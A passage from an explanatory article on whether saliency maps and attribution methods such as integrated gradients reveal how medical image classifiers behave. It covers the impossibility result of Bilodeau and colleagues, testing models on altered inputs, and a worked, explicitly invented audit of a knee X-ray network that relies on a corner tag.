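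If the chest covers half the image and contains 80 per cent of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. The DenseNet's typical values were close to this for both correct and false reports.

At the training hospital, the chance that a correct report had a higher $E$ than a false one was 0.484, about the same as guessing. The model's confidence did better, at 0.646. In Vietnam, $E$ was somewhat informative (0.618), but confidence was still better (0.685). Adding $E$ to an error detector tuned at the training hospital made it worse in Vietnam, because reports with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Vietnam.

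This is strong evidence against trusting a diagnosis just because the map highlights the chest. It is weaker evidence against maps in general, because a map that highlights the wrong lung gets as high an $E$ as one that highlights the correct lung. The study also had no human readers. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) describes a suitable design, in which three radiologists judged 160 X-rays with the model's prediction and again after seeing a map. Some of the maps were random, so the design can test whether even a random map would change the radiologists' minds.

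### What complete attributions can't reveal

Many users want to know how the output would change if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that users can't reliably infer this from the attributions of any complete and linear method, even when the attributions are correct. Such methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Linear here means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

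The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Completeness then fixes the attribution as

$$a=f(x)-f(x')$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. The attribution depends on the function's values at two points and says nothing about its slope at $x$. Take $x = 1$, $x' = 0$ and three functions that are made of straight lines:

- Function A is $x$ everywhere.
- Function B is $1.5x$ up to 0.8 and $2-x$ from there to 1.2.
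- Function C is $1-0.25x$ up to 0.8 and $x$ from there to 1.2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Gradient at 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A and B have the same attribution, but increasing the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C behave identically near 1, but their attributions differ. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

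Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the output would rise or fall, and answers "rise" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 1. They are right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1-p$, which is no better than tossing a coin. The general theorem extends this to any rule that uses only the attributions. The lowest chance of being right about models with one behaviour and the lowest chance for models with the other add up to at most 1.

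The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline, or at least some of the baselines if there are several, lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A black image normally meets this condition. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. The theorem doesn't apply if, for example, the user knows the model is linear.

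The result describes the worst case, so integrated gradients may still work well on typical trained networks. But in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, it performed about as well as guessing on almost every dataset. The raw gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and for small changes it correctly separates A from B.

Integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem is about what a user can't conclude from the resulting attributions. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is therefore misleading. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead.

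### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues respond to their own theorem by proposing to define the question precisely and run the model on changed inputs. One can check whether the output rises at 1.1 by computing it there, and whether a particular watermark affects a diagnosis by running the model with and without the watermark.

Testing a whole range of changes takes more runs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature, and we want to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can ever change the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over at least 0.01 of the range, which is a fifth of it. A random increase from the range therefore has at least a one in five chance of revealing a change. The probability that eleven random increases all miss it is at most $0.8^{11}$, or about 9 per cent. If the feature has no effect, the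 test never falsely reports a change.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect. Nobody could test every group of pixels in a photograph this way, so the user needs some idea of what to change.

Saliency maps can suggest which shortcut a model is using when the shortcut is visible and has a fixed place in the image. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used relevance maps to discover that a classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse. Other shortcuts have no fixed place in the image. For example, Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture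 detector that relied on the type of scanner, which may affect the whole image.

### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and an engineer notices that many of the X-rays have a tag in the corner. The numbers in this example are invented.

The engineer first writes down the hypothesis that the tag raises the score for arthritis enough to change diagnoses. They also decide what result would count against it, such as finding that adding the tag changes hardly more diagnoses than adding some other mark.

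Next, they compute maps for tagged X-rays using integrated gradients, with an average X-ray as the baseline and the difference between the logits for "arthritis" and "healthy" as the output to explain. The tag covers 1 per cent of the image but receives 30 per cent of the positive attribution. This suggests that the network may rely on the tag, but the maps of clean networks also highlighted tags.

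To test whether the tag is special, the engineer pastes a neutral mark of the same size and brightness onto untagged X-rays and computes their maps. The mark receives only 5 per cent. The engineer can also run TCAV with 100 untagged X-rays as the comparison images and the same 100 with the tag added as the concept images. The two sets differ only in the tag, which avoids the problem in the melanoma case, where the vectors didn't represent the signs they were named after.

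Finally, the engineer changes the X-rays and counts how many diagnoses switch:

| X-rays | Change | Diagnoses that switch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 untagged, diagnosed as healthy | Add the tag | 124 |
| The same 200 | Add the neutral mark | 8 |
| 200 tagged, diagnosed with arthritis | Fill in the tag from the pixels around it | 90 |
| The same 200 | Fill in an equal area in another corner | 4 |

The first two rows confirm the hypothesis. The tag changes 62 per cent of the diagnoses, plus or minus about 7 percentage points, while the neutral mark changes 4 per cent. No hospital should accept this network, even though Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds would class it as neither faulty nor clean.

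The third row shows that 45 per cent of the arthritis diagnoses depended on the tag. The network still diagnosed arthritis in the other 110 patients without it, perhaps because of their bones or because of another shortcut, such as the scanner. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest also removing the object or swapping backgrounds between classes. The engineer could cover the knee joint to see whether the network still reports arthritis, then test the network on X-rays from a hospital that uses other scanners and no tags.

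If the developer retrains the network with the tags covered, the engineer should repeat all four rows on new X-rays. A new map without a bright corner wouldn't be enough to show that the fault is fixed, because the network may still respond to the tag when it appears.
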